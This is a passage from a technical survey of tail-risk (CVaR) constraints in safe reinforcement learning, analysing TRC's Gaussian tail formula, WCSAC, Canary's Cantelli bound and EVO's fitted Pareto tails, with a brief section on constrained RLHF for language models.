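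Methods with similar names can address different problems. The "CVaR-PPO" baseline in *Return Capping* (2025) has no constraint. It applies PPO's update only to the worst fraction $\alpha$ of trajectories, so at $\alpha = 0.2$ it discards 80% of its data. Hou and colleagues describe BCPPO as tail-risk-aware, but it updates its multiplier using the mean cost.

Mixing conventions for $\alpha$ can cause bigger problems. *FinRL-DeepSeek* (2025) applies CPPO to stock trading and divides by $1 - \alpha$, as Ying and colleagues do, but gives $\alpha = 0.05$ as the setting for the worst 5%. With that value, the threshold settles where 95% of episodes lie below it, so the "tail" is almost the whole distribution and its average is close to the mean.

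### Tail risk in language-model training

Language models look like a promising case for estimating tails from samples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one response to one prompt is usually a complete episode, so a batch can contain hundreds of episodes, compared with twenty in a robot simulation. But no published study appears to fine-tune a language model with PPO under a limit on the CVaR of a separate cost.

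Existing work has parts of that combination. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) trains GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J to avoid toxic text, with CVaR as the objective. Training starts with all the data and later narrows to the worst responses, so that the model first learns to produce successful ones. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), by Liu and Zheng, uses the formula with a threshold, but again for the lower tail of reward. Tulane University's project page *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Fine-Tuning and Decoding* lists a constrained version as a planned task but has no results for it.

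The closest completed work is *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), which trains Qwen2.5-3B with a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. For each quantile of the cost distribution, they measure how far the trained model's cost lies below the starting model's. They count only the improvements and require their weighted average to be at least 10. One choice of weights covers only the upper tail, as CVaR does. The policy update is REINFORCE, a plain policy gradient, with two responses per prompt and an adaptive multiplier.

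Because the constraint counts only improvements, a model could satisfy it by becoming much better between the 90th and 99th percentiles of cost, even if it became far worse above the 99th. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the CVaR falls by the required amount if no quantile in the tail gets worse, and they expect this condition to hold approximately by the end of training.

Over three seeds, their cost model classified 97% of the CVaR-weighted model's responses as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF, which limits the average cost, and 55% for the starting model. Weighting all quantiles equally gave 92%, which suggests that the emphasis on the tail raised the share of safe responses. The CVaR-weighted model had a lower tail cost than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost, and Safe RLHF more often gave the more helpful response.

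On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini judged its response less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 28.6% of cases and more harmful in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. That gap was smaller than the variation between seeds. All of these figures compare one model with another, and Chittepu and colleagues do not report whether the CVaR fell by the 10 points the constraint was meant to ensure.

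## The Gaussian tail formula inside a trust region

A trust-region method has to predict the tail of a new policy's cost distribution before running the policy. CPO can use advantages to predict the average cost, but there is no equally simple way to predict the cost of the worst tenth of episodes. *TRC* (Kim and Oh, 2022) therefore assumes that the discounted episode cost follows a Gaussian distribution, so its mean and standard deviation determine the whole tail. TRC can estimate both using all the episodes in the batch, and use advantages to predict how a policy update will change them. However, the formula that TRC constrains equals the CVaR only if the Gaussian assumption holds.

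### From two moments to a tail average

Let $\varphi$ be the density of a standard Gaussian variable and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution function. The worst share $\alpha$ lies above the point $z = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)$. Since the derivative of $\varphi(x)$ is $-x\varphi(x)$, the average over that region is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_z^\infty x\,\varphi(x)\,dx = \frac{\varphi(z)}{\alpha}.$$

For a Gaussian cost with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, shifting and stretching this result gives

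$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \mu + k(\alpha)\,\sigma, \qquad k(\alpha) = \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha},$$

where the symmetry of $\varphi$ allows $\alpha$ to replace $1-\alpha$. The factor $k$ is 0 at $\alpha = 1$, where the CVaR is simply the mean. It is about 0.80 at $\alpha = 0.5$, 1.65 at 0.125, 1.75 at 0.1 and 2.67 at 0.01.

Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, used this approach to train simulated cars, with the lower tail of return as the objective and no separate cost. They chose it mainly for speed, because the algorithm needs a CVaR for every state, action and tail share in every update, and sampling each one would take far too long. They also note that the Gaussian is the maximum-entropy distribution for a given mean and variance. It therefore assumes the least beyond those two values, but its tail is not necessarily correct. The formula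 printed in their paper applies $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ to $\alpha$ itself, which gives a factor of 0.74 at $\alpha = 0.1$ instead of 1.75. Later papers use the correct factor.

Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), which Yang, Simão, Tindemans and Spaan published in 2021, introduced the formula to deep safe reinforcement learning. *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, 2023) describes the algorithm in full. WCSAC is off-policy, so it stores old experience and trains on it repeatedly. One network predicts the mean of the discounted future cost from a state and action, another predicts its variance, and the formula combines the two into a tail cost. The policy maximises predicted reward minus $\lambda$ times this tail cost, and $\lambda$ rises when the tail cost of the sampled states and actions exceeds the limit. WCSAC therefore applies the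 formula at every point of an episode, whereas TRC applies it once, to the cost from the start of the episode.

### Two cost distributions that are not Gaussian

Two simple distributions with the same mean show how far off the formula can be at $\alpha = 0.1$.

| Episode cost | Mean | Standard deviation | Formula | True CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | 10 | 30 | 63 | 100 |
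| 0 or 20 with equal probability | 10 | 10 | 28 | 20 |

The first row is the 90/10 policy again. The formula underestimates the policy's tail cost by more than a third. Cantelli's bound, which holds for any distribution, would use a factor of 3 here and give exactly 100. In the second row, the formula gives a tail average higher than any possible cost.

More generally, suppose that a share $p$ of episodes has the same high cost and the rest cost nothing. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the formula underestimates the CVaR when $p$ is between about 4% and 25%, and overestimates it otherwise. The dangerous disasters are therefore those about as frequent as the tail share $\alpha$, while for very rare ones the formula is cautious. If one episode in a hundred costs 100, the worst ten in every hundred are that episode and nine that cost nothing, so the true CVaR is 10, while the formula gives 18.

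The formula also penalizes spread in either direction, so it can rank a worse policy above a better one. An agent that incurs a cost of 20 in every episode has no spread, so the formula gives 20, which is within a budget of 25. The agent in the second row incurs a cost of 20 only half the time, but the formula puts it over budget. The true CVaR is 20 for both. A policy gradient based on the formula can therefore increase the cost of low-cost episodes, because this narrows the distribution.

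### A critic for squared cost

TRC gets the standard deviation from the expected squared cost. Write $C_t$ for the discounted cost from step $t$ onwards, so that $C_t = c_t + \gamma C_{t+1}$. Squaring gives

$$C_t^2 = c_t^2 + 2\gamma\, c_t\, C_{t+1} + \gamma^2 C_{t+1}^2.$$

The ordinary cost critic $V_C$ already predicts $C_{t+1}$, so only the last term needs a new network. TRC adds a critic $S_C(s)$ for the expected square of the cost from state $s$ onwards. Its one-step target is

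$$y_t = c_t^2 + 2\gamma\, c_t V_C(s_{t+1}) + \gamma^2 S_C(s_{t+1}),$$

and the temporal-difference error is $y_t - S_C(s_t)$. With $J_C$ and $J_S$ for the averages of $V_C$ and $S_C$ over starting states, the variance of the episode cost is $J_S - J_C^2$.

WCSAC learns the variance directly, following Tang and colleagues. The squared cost suits a trust region better than the variance does because it behaves almost like an ordinary value function, with $c_t^2 + 2\gamma c_t V_C(s_{t+1})$ as the per-step cost and $\gamma^2$ as the discount factor. Kim and Oh can therefore define an advantage for it, $A_S(s,a)$, and estimate it over several steps, as PPO and CPO do for reward. A parameter between 0 and 1 sets how much the estimate relies on observed outcomes rather than the critic's predictions, and they set it to 0.97.

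The loss for the new critic is $S_C + y - 2\sqrt{S_C\,y}$, which equals $(\sqrt{S_C}-\sqrt{y})^2$. This loss keeps a few very large targets from dominating training, but it biases the critic downward, because the network fits the average of $\sqrt{y}$, and the square of that average is lower than the average of $y$ whenever the targets vary.

This bias can be large. Suppose that each bad episode of the 90/10 policy consists of a single collision costing 100, ignore discounting, and train the critic on the outcomes of whole episodes. From the start of an episode, the target is 10,000 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, so the true expected square is 1,000. The target's square root averages 10, so the critic settles at 100, which is also the square of the mean cost. The estimated variance is therefore zero, and the formula gives a CVaR of 10 for a policy whose true CVaR is 100. TRC's mixed targets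 reduce this bias but do not remove it. The effect on the constraint also depends on whether $J_S$ comes from the critic, as its definition suggests, or directly from observed episodes.

Kim and Oh compared three settings of the mixing parameter on one task. Using only observed outcomes gave a score similar to the 0.97 setting but more safety violations, which they attribute to noisy targets. The bias may also have contributed. Using only one-step predictions gave the lowest score.

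### The bound for an untried policy

To predict how $J_S$ will change, TRC needs a surrogate like the one for average cost. The discount factor is now $\gamma^2$, so the states need different weights. Kim and Oh define the doubly discounted state distribution,

$$d_2^\pi(s) = (1-\gamma^2)\sum_{t=0}^\infty \gamma^{2t}\, P(s_t = s \mid \pi).$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first 69 steps carry half the weight in the ordinary discounted distribution, and the first 35 steps carry half in this one. For a new policy $\pi'$ with probability ratio $\rho$, the two surrogates are

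$$\tilde J_C = J_C(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\big[\rho A_C\big], \qquad \tilde J_S = J_S(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{d_2^\pi}\big[\rho A_S\big],$$

where $d^\pi$ is the ordinary discounted distribution. Kim and Oh then prove that

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C_{\pi'}) \;\le\; \tilde J_C + k(\alpha)\sqrt{\tilde J_S - \tilde J_C^{\,2}} \;+\; B\,D(\pi',\pi).$$

Here $D$ is the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state (the total variation distance), and $B$ depends on the critics, the discount factor and the new policy's standard deviation. The left side is the CVaR if the cost distribution is Gaussian. For any other distribution, the theorem bounds the value of the Gaussian formula but not the true CVaR.

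The algorithm drops the last term. Kim and Oh reason that keeping it would force very small steps, and that it is small anyway when the trust region keeps $\pi'$ close to $\pi$. CPO makes the same simplification with better justification, because the coefficient of the divergence in its bound also shrinks as the two policies approach each other, which makes the dropped term second order. In TRC's bound, one part of $B$ is the product of the largest predicted cost and the average cost. This part does not shrink, so the dropped term can be as large as the change that the surrogate captures.

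The missing part comes from a cross term in the squared cost. Let $G_t$ be the discounted cost incurred before step $t$, and let $C_t$ be the cost from step $t$ onwards, discounted to step $t$. The total is $C = G_t + \gamma^t C_t$, so its square contains the cross term $2\gamma^t G_t C_t$. If a policy change at step $t$ raises $C_t$, the cross term rises in proportion to $G_t$. TRC's squared-cost advantage counts only the cost from step $t$ onwards, so the surrogate leaves this change out.

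A two-step episode without discounting shows the effect. The first step always has a cost of 10. The second step adds a cost of 1 if the policy takes a risky action, which it does with probability 0.10 before an update and 0.11 after it.

| Quantity | Before | After, true | After, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 10.10 | 10.11 | 10.11 |
| Expected squared cost | 102.10 | 102.31 | 102.11 |
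| Variance | 0.090 | 0.098 | −0.102 |

The true variance rises slightly, but the surrogate gives a negative variance, which has no square root. An exact first-order surrogate would add the cross term, $2\gamma^t G_t$ times the ordinary cost advantage. The error from omitting this term is small while $G_t$ is near zero, as in an episode without incidents. It is largest in the episodes that make up the tail, where high costs have already accumulated.

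### The update and its recovery step

Each TRC iteration maximises the reward surrogate while keeping the tail formula at or below $d/(1-\gamma)$ and the average KL divergence at or below $\delta$. The practical version uses CPO's linear and quadratic approximations, and only the constraint's starting value and its gradient change. The gradient is

$$b = \nabla \tilde J_C + \frac{k(\alpha)}{2\sigma}\big(\nabla \tilde J_S - 2J_C\,\nabla \tilde J_C\big),$$

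where $\sigma$ is the current standard deviation. When $\sigma$ is close to zero, dividing by it turns small errors in the two critics into large changes of direction, so the method can become erratic just when the policy has become very consistent.

If no permitted step satisfies the linearised constraint, TRC takes CPO's recovery step, with the tail formula in place of the average cost. According to Oh's lecture slides, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a line search determines the final step, as in CPO. The search can catch linearisation errors, but not errors in the surrogates or the Gaussian assumption.

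The approximations err in different directions:

| Exact quantity | What TRC uses | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the worst episodes | Gaussian formula | Too low if moderately rare episodes cause most of the cost, too high if the costs have a low ceiling |
| Total cost of the episode | Discounted cost | Too low if costs come late, too high if they come early |
| Expected squared cost | Critic fitted to square roots | Too low when outcomes vary |
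| Squared cost of the new policy | Surrogate without the divergence term | Misses part of any rise or fall, more so after costly steps |
| Upper bound on the formula | Bound without the divergence term | Too low, so no longer a bound |
| Curved constraint | Flat plane | Too high for a given change in action probabilities, either way for a change in network parameters |
| KL divergence | Quadratic approximation | Step slightly too long or too short |

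The tangent plane errs towards caution because it never falls below the tail formula, which is concave in the two surrogates. The surrogates are themselves linear in the action probabilities. Several of the other errors are on the unsafe side, and the method does not ensure that the errors cancel, so only experiments can show whether TRC controls the tail.

### Safety Gym and the Jackal robot

Kim and Oh trained TRC in Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium. A robot must reach a series of goals without crossing hazard areas, and every episode starts with a goal and eight hazards in random places. They used a simple point robot, a car and a four-legged robot called doggo. Doggo is hard to train from scratch, so they first taught it to walk to a given position and then let the safe policy choose the positions. The tail share was 0.125 and the limit was 0.025 per step, or 25 over an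 episode of 1,000 steps.

Two baselines, CPO and the Lagrangian trust-region method TRPO-L, limit average cost. Kim and Oh ran both at three limits and report the best result. The CVaR baselines were WCSAC, the trajectory algorithm of Chow and colleagues (PG-CVaR) and CPPO, all with the same limit as TRC. CPPO originally constrains low returns, so the version used here must be an adaptation.

The table shows averages over five training runs. The score is an episode's total reward divided by one plus its number of hazard entries. The hazard entries per step are beside each score, with the reported CVaR in brackets. Kim and Oh give no doggo results for three of the methods.

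| Method | Point, score | Point, entries | Car, score | Car, entries | Doggo, score | Doggo, entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRC | 12.9 | 0.003 (0.017) | 15.6 | 0.002 (0.016) | 11.1 | 0.004 (0.019) |
| CPO | 8.3 | 0.020 (0.058) | 12.9 | 0.011 (0.041) | 6.0 | 0.021 (0.056) |
| WCSAC | −0.2 | 0.016 (0.167) | 5.6 | 0.003 (0.067) | 10.5 | 0.001 (0.009) |
| TRPO-L | 6.1 | 0.022 (0.060) | 4.2 | 0.023 (0.102) | – | – |
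| PG-CVaR | 0.0 | 0.026 (0.158) | −0.4 | 0.024 (0.135) | – | – |
| CPPO | −1.7 | 0.019 (0.124) | −1.2 | 0.006 (0.052) | – | – |

TRC has the highest score on every task, and its reported CVaR is always below the limit of 0.025. The only other method to get below the limit is WCSAC, on doggo. But the score heavily favours low violation counts. Ten hazard entries divide the reward by eleven, so a method that collects more reward but enters hazards more often ranks far lower. Kim and Oh chose this measure because policies with fewer violations tend to collect less reward, but the table doesn't show how much reward TRC gave up.

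PG-CVaR and CPPO earned almost no reward, and their reported CVaRs were two to six times the limit. Kim and Oh attribute this to noise in estimating the tail from samples, and they observed that the two methods' violations fluctuated widely during training. They suggest that WCSAC's violations early in training drove the multiplier so high that the policy stopped pursuing the goal.

For the fourth task, they trained a policy in simulation, then ran it among real obstacles on a Jackal, a small wheeled robot, with no further training. A collision ended the episode and incurred a cost equal to the number of steps left, so one collision could make up most of the total cost. They ran each method for ten episodes.

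| Method | Reward | Entries per step (reported CVaR) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRC | 12.5 | 0.004 (0.024) | 0 of 10 |
| CPO | 3.2 | 0.276 (0.704) | 4 of 10 |
| WCSAC | −0.6 | 0.000 (0.000) | 0 of 10 |

WCSAC stayed safe because it made no progress on the task. TRC's lead over CPO looks real, but ten episodes without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about a quarter. The paper's headline figure, an average performance 1.93 times that of the second-best method, depends heavily on the Jackal task. The ratio was 3.91 for the Jackal, 1.55 for the point robot, 1.21 for the car and 1.06 for doggo, and the average without the Jackal is 1.27.

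### A tail computed with its own assumption

Kim and Oh calculated the CVaR values in these tables by putting the mean and variance of the hazard entries per episode into the Gaussian formula, not by averaging over the worst observed episodes. The evaluation therefore relies on the same assumption it should test, and if the formula misses a heavy tail in training, the reported CVaR values will miss it too.

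The reported numbers show that the Gaussian assumption is wrong for hazard entries. For the point robot, a mean of 0.003 and a CVaR of 0.017 imply a standard deviation of 0.0085. A Gaussian with these values would put more than a third of episodes below zero, which is impossible for a count. If the means and standard deviations are accurate, Cantelli's bound puts the true tail averages in simulation at no more than about 0.025 for the point robot and the car and 0.028 for doggo. TRC's policies may therefore have exceeded the limit of 0.025, but only slightly.

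The Jackal result is less reassuring. A mean of 0.004 and a CVaR of 0.024 imply a standard deviation of about 0.012. Ten non-negative episode rates can have that mean and standard deviation only if nearly all the hazard entries happened in one episode, at a rate of about 0.04 per step. The worst eighth of ten episodes consists of that episode and a quarter of the next worst, and its average rate is about 0.03. So if the mean and variance describe the ten test episodes, the observed tail average was above the limit, although the formula put it just below. A tail of 1.25 episodes is little evidence about the policy in general, but this result shows that the choice of formula can decide whether a policy passes.

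A further mismatch concerns the cost itself. TRC trains on a smooth function of distance,

$$c = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(w\,(r - \text{distance to the nearest hazard})\big),$$

where $r$ is the hazard's radius and $w$ sets the steepness. The cost is 0.5 at the edge, rises towards 1 inside and fades gradually outside. The evaluation counts hazard entries instead. A robot that skirts a hazard without touching it incurs training cost but no entry, so for a policy that spends most of its time just outside hazards, the training constraint is stricter than the reported one. This may explain why TRC's average entries were so far below the limit. The smooth cost probably suits the Gaussian assumption better as well, since it adds up many small contributions where the count is often zero. Good results on hazard entries therefore do not show that the formula was accurate for the quantity that TRC constrained.

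### Reusing old data

TRC discards each batch after one update. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (Kim and Oh, 2022), published three months later, removed this restriction in a version called OffTRC. OffTRC keeps a buffer of past experience and uses surrogates that account for the different policies that gathered it. These surrogates become unreliable when the current policy has moved far from the data, so OffTRC also adapts the size of the trust region to keep the new policy near the buffer. It replaces the multi-step advantages, including the one for squared cost, with an off-policy estimator, but keeps the Gaussian assumption. The experiments on HalfCheetah, Safety Gym tasks and the Jackal count a violation at each step where the smoothed cost is at least 0.5. This brings the count closer to the training cost, but it again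 doesn't measure the average over the worst episodes. The group later replaced the Gaussian critic in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2023), which combined a trust region with a critic for the whole cost distribution.

### Observed tails under a Gaussian critic

The best available measurements of real tails under the formula come from WCSAC. Yang ran 300 test episodes of a point robot in an environment with one fixed hazard and a cost limit of 15. The version trained at $\alpha = 0.1$ had an average cost of 14.3 over its worst tenth of episodes, so it met the tail bound. A Lagrangian version of the same algorithm, which limited the average cost, had a mean of 14.3 and a tail average of 142. Meeting the tail bound reduced return from 0.27 to −0.43.

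Yang also designed a game to test the Gaussian assumption on its own. A spy goes on up to 100 missions, each with a random cost that depends on how much risk the spy takes. In one version, every spy completes all the missions, so the total cost is a sum of many independent amounts and is close to Gaussian. In the other, spies who have gained too little after five missions retire early, which splits the total costs into a low cluster and a high one. With the near-Gaussian costs, WCSAC met its limit at every tail share. With the split costs, it met the limit only at tail shares of about 0.7 and above, and exceeded it by more as the tail share shrank. This is the clearest evidence that the shape of the distribution matters, because little else differs between the two versions.

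Tetteh and Fleming tested their own implementation of WCSAC on four locomotion tasks, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and a budget of 25. They ran 100 test episodes for each of three training runs.

| Task | Return | Observed CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,756 | 0 |
| Ant | −683 | 4.5 |
| Walker2d | 481 | 34 |
| Hopper | 1,016 | 180 |

Every run met the tail bound on HalfCheetah and Ant, although the Ant policies did not perform the task. On Walker2d and Hopper, at least one run exceeded the bound. These failures are weaker evidence against the formula than they seem, because Tetteh and Fleming fixed the weight on the tail cost at 5 for all four tasks. Training therefore did not use the budget, and nothing increased the weight when the tail cost was too high.

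A different problem appeared in Yang's more complex navigation tasks, where the critic evidently predicted too low an average cost. With a limit of 25 and $\alpha = 0.5$, the observed tail average was 38 for a point robot with several hazards and 63 for a car among moving obstacles. Yang warns that the Gaussian shape can underestimate the tail, but WCSAC also failed at $\alpha = 1$, with mean costs of 40 and 65. At that setting $k$ is zero, so the standard deviation drops out and only the predicted mean matters. In both tasks the multiplier soon settled at a low value, as if the policy already met its limit, and Yang concludes that the algorithm treated an unsafe policy as safe. A better model of the tail's shape would not by itself have corrected the error in the predicted mean.

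## Moment bounds, fitted tails and reference distributions

Three later on-policy methods replace the Gaussian assumption. Canary still uses the mean and variance of episode cost but assumes the worst distribution that has them. EVO fits a curve to the high costs it has observed. SteinGate checks whether a batch of episode costs resembles a distribution that the user has declared safe. All three build on CPO's trust-region update, and none states its constraint as a CVaR. Canary and EVO are designed to limit the VaR, although Canary's condition is strict enough to imply the CVaR bound too. SteinGate limits a smoothed frequency of expensive episodes.

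### Canary and the worst distribution

Tangri and Calliess want at most a share $\alpha$ of episodes to cost more than the budget $d$. (They write $\varepsilon$ for the share and $\ell$ for the budget, and a February 2026 version of their paper calls the method VaR-CPO.) They start from Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. For any $x > 0$,

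$$P(C - \mu \ge x) \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + x^2}.$$

Setting $x = d - \mu$ and requiring the right side to be at most $\alpha$ gives Canary's constraint:

$$\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha} - 1\Big)\sigma^2 \;\le\; (d-\mu)^2, \qquad \mu \le d.$$

The second condition is necessary because a policy with a mean far above the budget would also satisfy the first. Taking square roots makes the constraint comparable with the Gaussian formula:

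$$\mu + \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}\;\sigma \;\le\; d.$$

Only the factor on $\sigma$ differs, but the gap grows quickly as the tail share shrinks.

| Tail share $\alpha$ | Gaussian factor | Cantelli factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 3.00 |
| 0.02 | 2.42 | 7.00 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 9.95 |

The left side of this constraint is also the largest CVaR that any distribution with this mean and variance can have. To see why, suppose that the worst share $\alpha$ of episodes averages $\mu + t$. The other episodes must then average $\mu - \alpha t/(1-\alpha)$, and the difference between the two groups alone contributes a variance of

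$$\alpha t^2 + (1-\alpha)\Big(\frac{\alpha t}{1-\alpha}\Big)^2 = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,t^2.$$

This cannot exceed $\sigma^2$, so $t$ is at most $\sigma\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$. It reaches that value when all costs within each group are equal, which leaves only two possible costs.

The 90/10 policy has such a distribution, so at $\alpha = 0.1$ the bound equals its true CVaR: $10 + 3 \times 30 = 100$. In the squared form, $9 \times 900 = 8{,}100 = (100 - 10)^2$, so the policy passes only if the budget is at least 100. An exact VaR limit would let it pass at a budget of 25. Canary is designed to limit the VaR, but it therefore also keeps the CVaR within the budget when it meets its constraint with accurate moments.

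Cantelli's bound makes Canary reject many safe policies. For the policy with a single cost of 100 in every hundred episodes, the true CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 10, but the bound is about 31, which is over a budget of 25. The distribution that reaches this bound has negative costs, which cannot occur here. For non-negative costs, the CVaR is never more than $\mu/\alpha$, because the total cost of the worst episodes cannot exceed the total cost of all episodes. This simpler bound, which Canary does not use, gives exactly 10 in this example and is tighter than Cantelli's at $\alpha = 0.1$ whenever the standard deviation is more than three times the mean.

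### Squared cost as a sum over steps

To predict the variance of a new policy, Canary needs a surrogate for the expected squared cost. It adds two numbers to the state, the current discount $\gamma^t$ and the discounted cost so far, $y_t = \sum_{k<t}\gamma^k c_k$. The square of the episode cost is then a sum of per-step terms:

$$C^2 = \sum_t \gamma^t\big(\gamma^t c_t^2 + 2 y_t c_t\big).$$

Without discounting, a cost of 10 followed by a cost of 1 gives $100 + (1 + 2 \times 10 \times 1) = 121$, which is $11^2$. A standard critic can learn this sum, and the usual advantages can predict how it will change.

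The term $2y_tc_t$, which TRC's surrogate omits, accounts for costs already incurred. In the two-step example where that omission produced a negative variance, Canary's surrogate correctly gives an expected squared cost of 102.31 and a variance of 0.098. The policy also receives the episode's accumulated cost as input, as in the enlarged state of Chow and colleagues.

The squared mean $\mu^2$ in the constraint still has no per-step form because it is a product of two averages, so Canary squares its surrogate for the mean. The resulting constraint contains no square root, so its gradient has no division by $\sigma$, unlike TRC's.

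### Canary's update and its three tiers

Canary uses CPO's approximations and chooses one of three updates, depending on what a single step can achieve:

- If a permitted step can satisfy both constraints, Canary maximises reward subject to them.
- If a permitted step can bring the mean within the budget but cannot satisfy Cantelli's condition, Canary ignores reward and gets as close to the condition as it can while keeping the mean within the budget.
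- If no permitted step can bring the mean within the budget, Canary lowers the mean as far as the trust region allows.

The order matters because when $\mu$ is above $d$, raising it further increases $(d-\mu)^2$ and makes the squared constraint appear better satisfied. Optimizing for Cantelli's condition from there could therefore increase costs.

CPO bounds how far one update can overshoot the constraint limit, and Tangri and Calliess extend this bound to their own constraint. Their bound leaves out estimation error and grows without limit as the cost discount factor approaches 1. Their experiments use undiscounted costs, so the theorem provides no guarantee for them.

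### Safety and reward under Canary

The experiments allow at most 2% of episodes to exceed the cost budget. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs forward, and the cost is the energy it uses, with a budget of 150. PointGoal is a version of the Safety-Gymnasium navigation task with a budget of 100. IcyLake is a four-by-four grid where each visit to an icy tile adds 1 to the cost, and the budget is 5.5.

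CPO here gives each over-budget episode a cost of 1, so it directly limits how often episodes go over budget. CVaR-CPO is a trust-region method whose critic estimates the whole cost distribution. The table shows the share of episodes over budget in the second half of training, averaged over 30 runs, and, in brackets, the share of runs that met the 2% limit.

| Method | EcoAnt, over budget | EcoAnt, return | PointGoal, over budget | PointGoal, return | IcyLake, over budget | IcyLake, return |
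|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2% (100%) | 81 | 1.1% (87%) | 4.0 | 1.6% (87%) | 0.67 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8% (0%) | 123 | 1.5% (87%) | 6.4 | 2.0% (53%) | 0.93 |
| CPPO | 4.8% (3%) | 48 | 4.5% (47%) | 7.3 | 35.4% (0%) | 1.00 |
| CPO | 3.0% (0%) | 203 | 6.0% (0%) | 12.1 | 4.1% (7%) | 0.96 |
| PPO | 69.4% (0%) | 1,321 | 51.2% (0%) | 69.0 | 30.8% (0%) | 1.00 |

Canary has the fewest over-budget episodes on every task. A CVaR constraint at $\alpha = 0.02$ should also keep violations below 2%. Most of the CVaR-CPO and CPPO runs on EcoAnt exceeded that rate, so they broke their own tail bound as well. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain CPPO's failures, because CPPO was the only method for which Tangri and Calliess searched for good settings. On IcyLake, all twelve settings they tried left at least 32% of episodes over budget.

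Safety greatly reduced reward on EcoAnt, where Canary had only a tenth of the permitted violations and earned 40% of CPO's return. CPO exceeded the limit by only one percentage point. On IcyLake, Canary earned about 28% less than CVaR-CPO. The difference in PointGoal is too uncertain to interpret because the standard error of CVaR-CPO's return is 2.0.

Despite the low violation rates, every run on EcoAnt and PointGoal ended up violating Canary's own constraint, Cantelli's condition, on average. The condition requires a budget at least 7 standard deviations above the mean cost, but the budget was typically 6.1 above on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal. The policies still met the 2% limit because their cost distributions were milder than the worst case. The argument that Canary also keeps the CVaR within the budget does not apply to these policies, and Tangri and Calliess do not report their CVaR.

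This also shows how Canary can miss policies that earn more and meet the VaR limit. If an environment's own randomness makes Cantelli's condition unattainable, Canary may keep taking recovery steps, which ignore reward. On IcyLake, 22 of the 30 runs did satisfy the condition, and some of the lost reward there came from stopping short of the boundary. In a separate IcyLake sweep of the permitted share, with 500 runs per setting and a budget of 15, violation rates were a quarter to half of the limits.

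### How far a Gaussian tail is off

Tangri and Calliess also used the mean and variance of their trained policies' episode costs to define a Gaussian distribution. It predicts about one over-budget episode in a billion for EcoAnt and one in ten million for PointGoal. The observed rates were about two million times higher for EcoAnt and thirty thousand times higher for PointGoal.

These ratios concern the probability of an episode five or six standard deviations above the mean, and the error in a CVaR can be much smaller. If the typical PointGoal figures describe a single policy, 1.1% of episodes lie at least 5 standard deviations above the mean, just over half of the worst 2%. The CVaR is then at least 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.4 under the Gaussian formula. Cantelli's bound allows a CVaR of up to 7 standard deviations above the mean, so the Gaussian formula could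 understate it slightly or severely. For EcoAnt, violations were too rare for this calculation to show any error in the CVaR.

Worst-case moment bounds also have a statistical advantage, because every episode with a cost contributes to the estimated mean and variance, and the noise in these estimates does not grow as $\alpha$ shrinks. But the mean and variance alone cannot distinguish a dangerous tail from a harmless one, so some methods fit the tail itself.

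### EVO's fitted tail

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the high costs. Extreme value theory justifies this choice. For a broad class of distributions, the amount by which a variable exceeds a boundary $u$ approximately follows

$$P(C - u \le x \mid C > u) \approx 1 - \Big(1 + \frac{\xi x}{s}\Big)^{-1/\xi}$$

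when $u$ is high enough. The scale $s$ sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape $\xi$ sets how fast large excesses become rare. A positive $\xi$ means a heavy tail, and a negative one means that costs have a maximum. QCPO, an earlier method with a quantile critic, uses a Weibull tail for a similar purpose.

EVO estimates $s$ and $\xi$ by maximum likelihood from the episodes above the boundary. Let $p$ be the share of episodes above it, and let $\nu$ be the further share of episodes that the constraint should cover. The fitted distance from the boundary to the required quantile is

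$$m = \frac{s}{\xi}\Big[\Big(1 - \frac{\nu}{p}\Big)^{-\xi} - 1\Big].$$

If the fit is right, $u + m$ is the VaR at tail share $p - \nu$, so EVO's stated constraint, $u + m \le d$, limits a VaR. The fit would also give the CVaR in closed form when $\xi < 1$, but EVO does not use it.

EVO sets the boundary $u$ to the mean cost. Its trust-region update is therefore CPO's with an added margin:

$$J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\rho\, A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] + m \;\le\; d.$$

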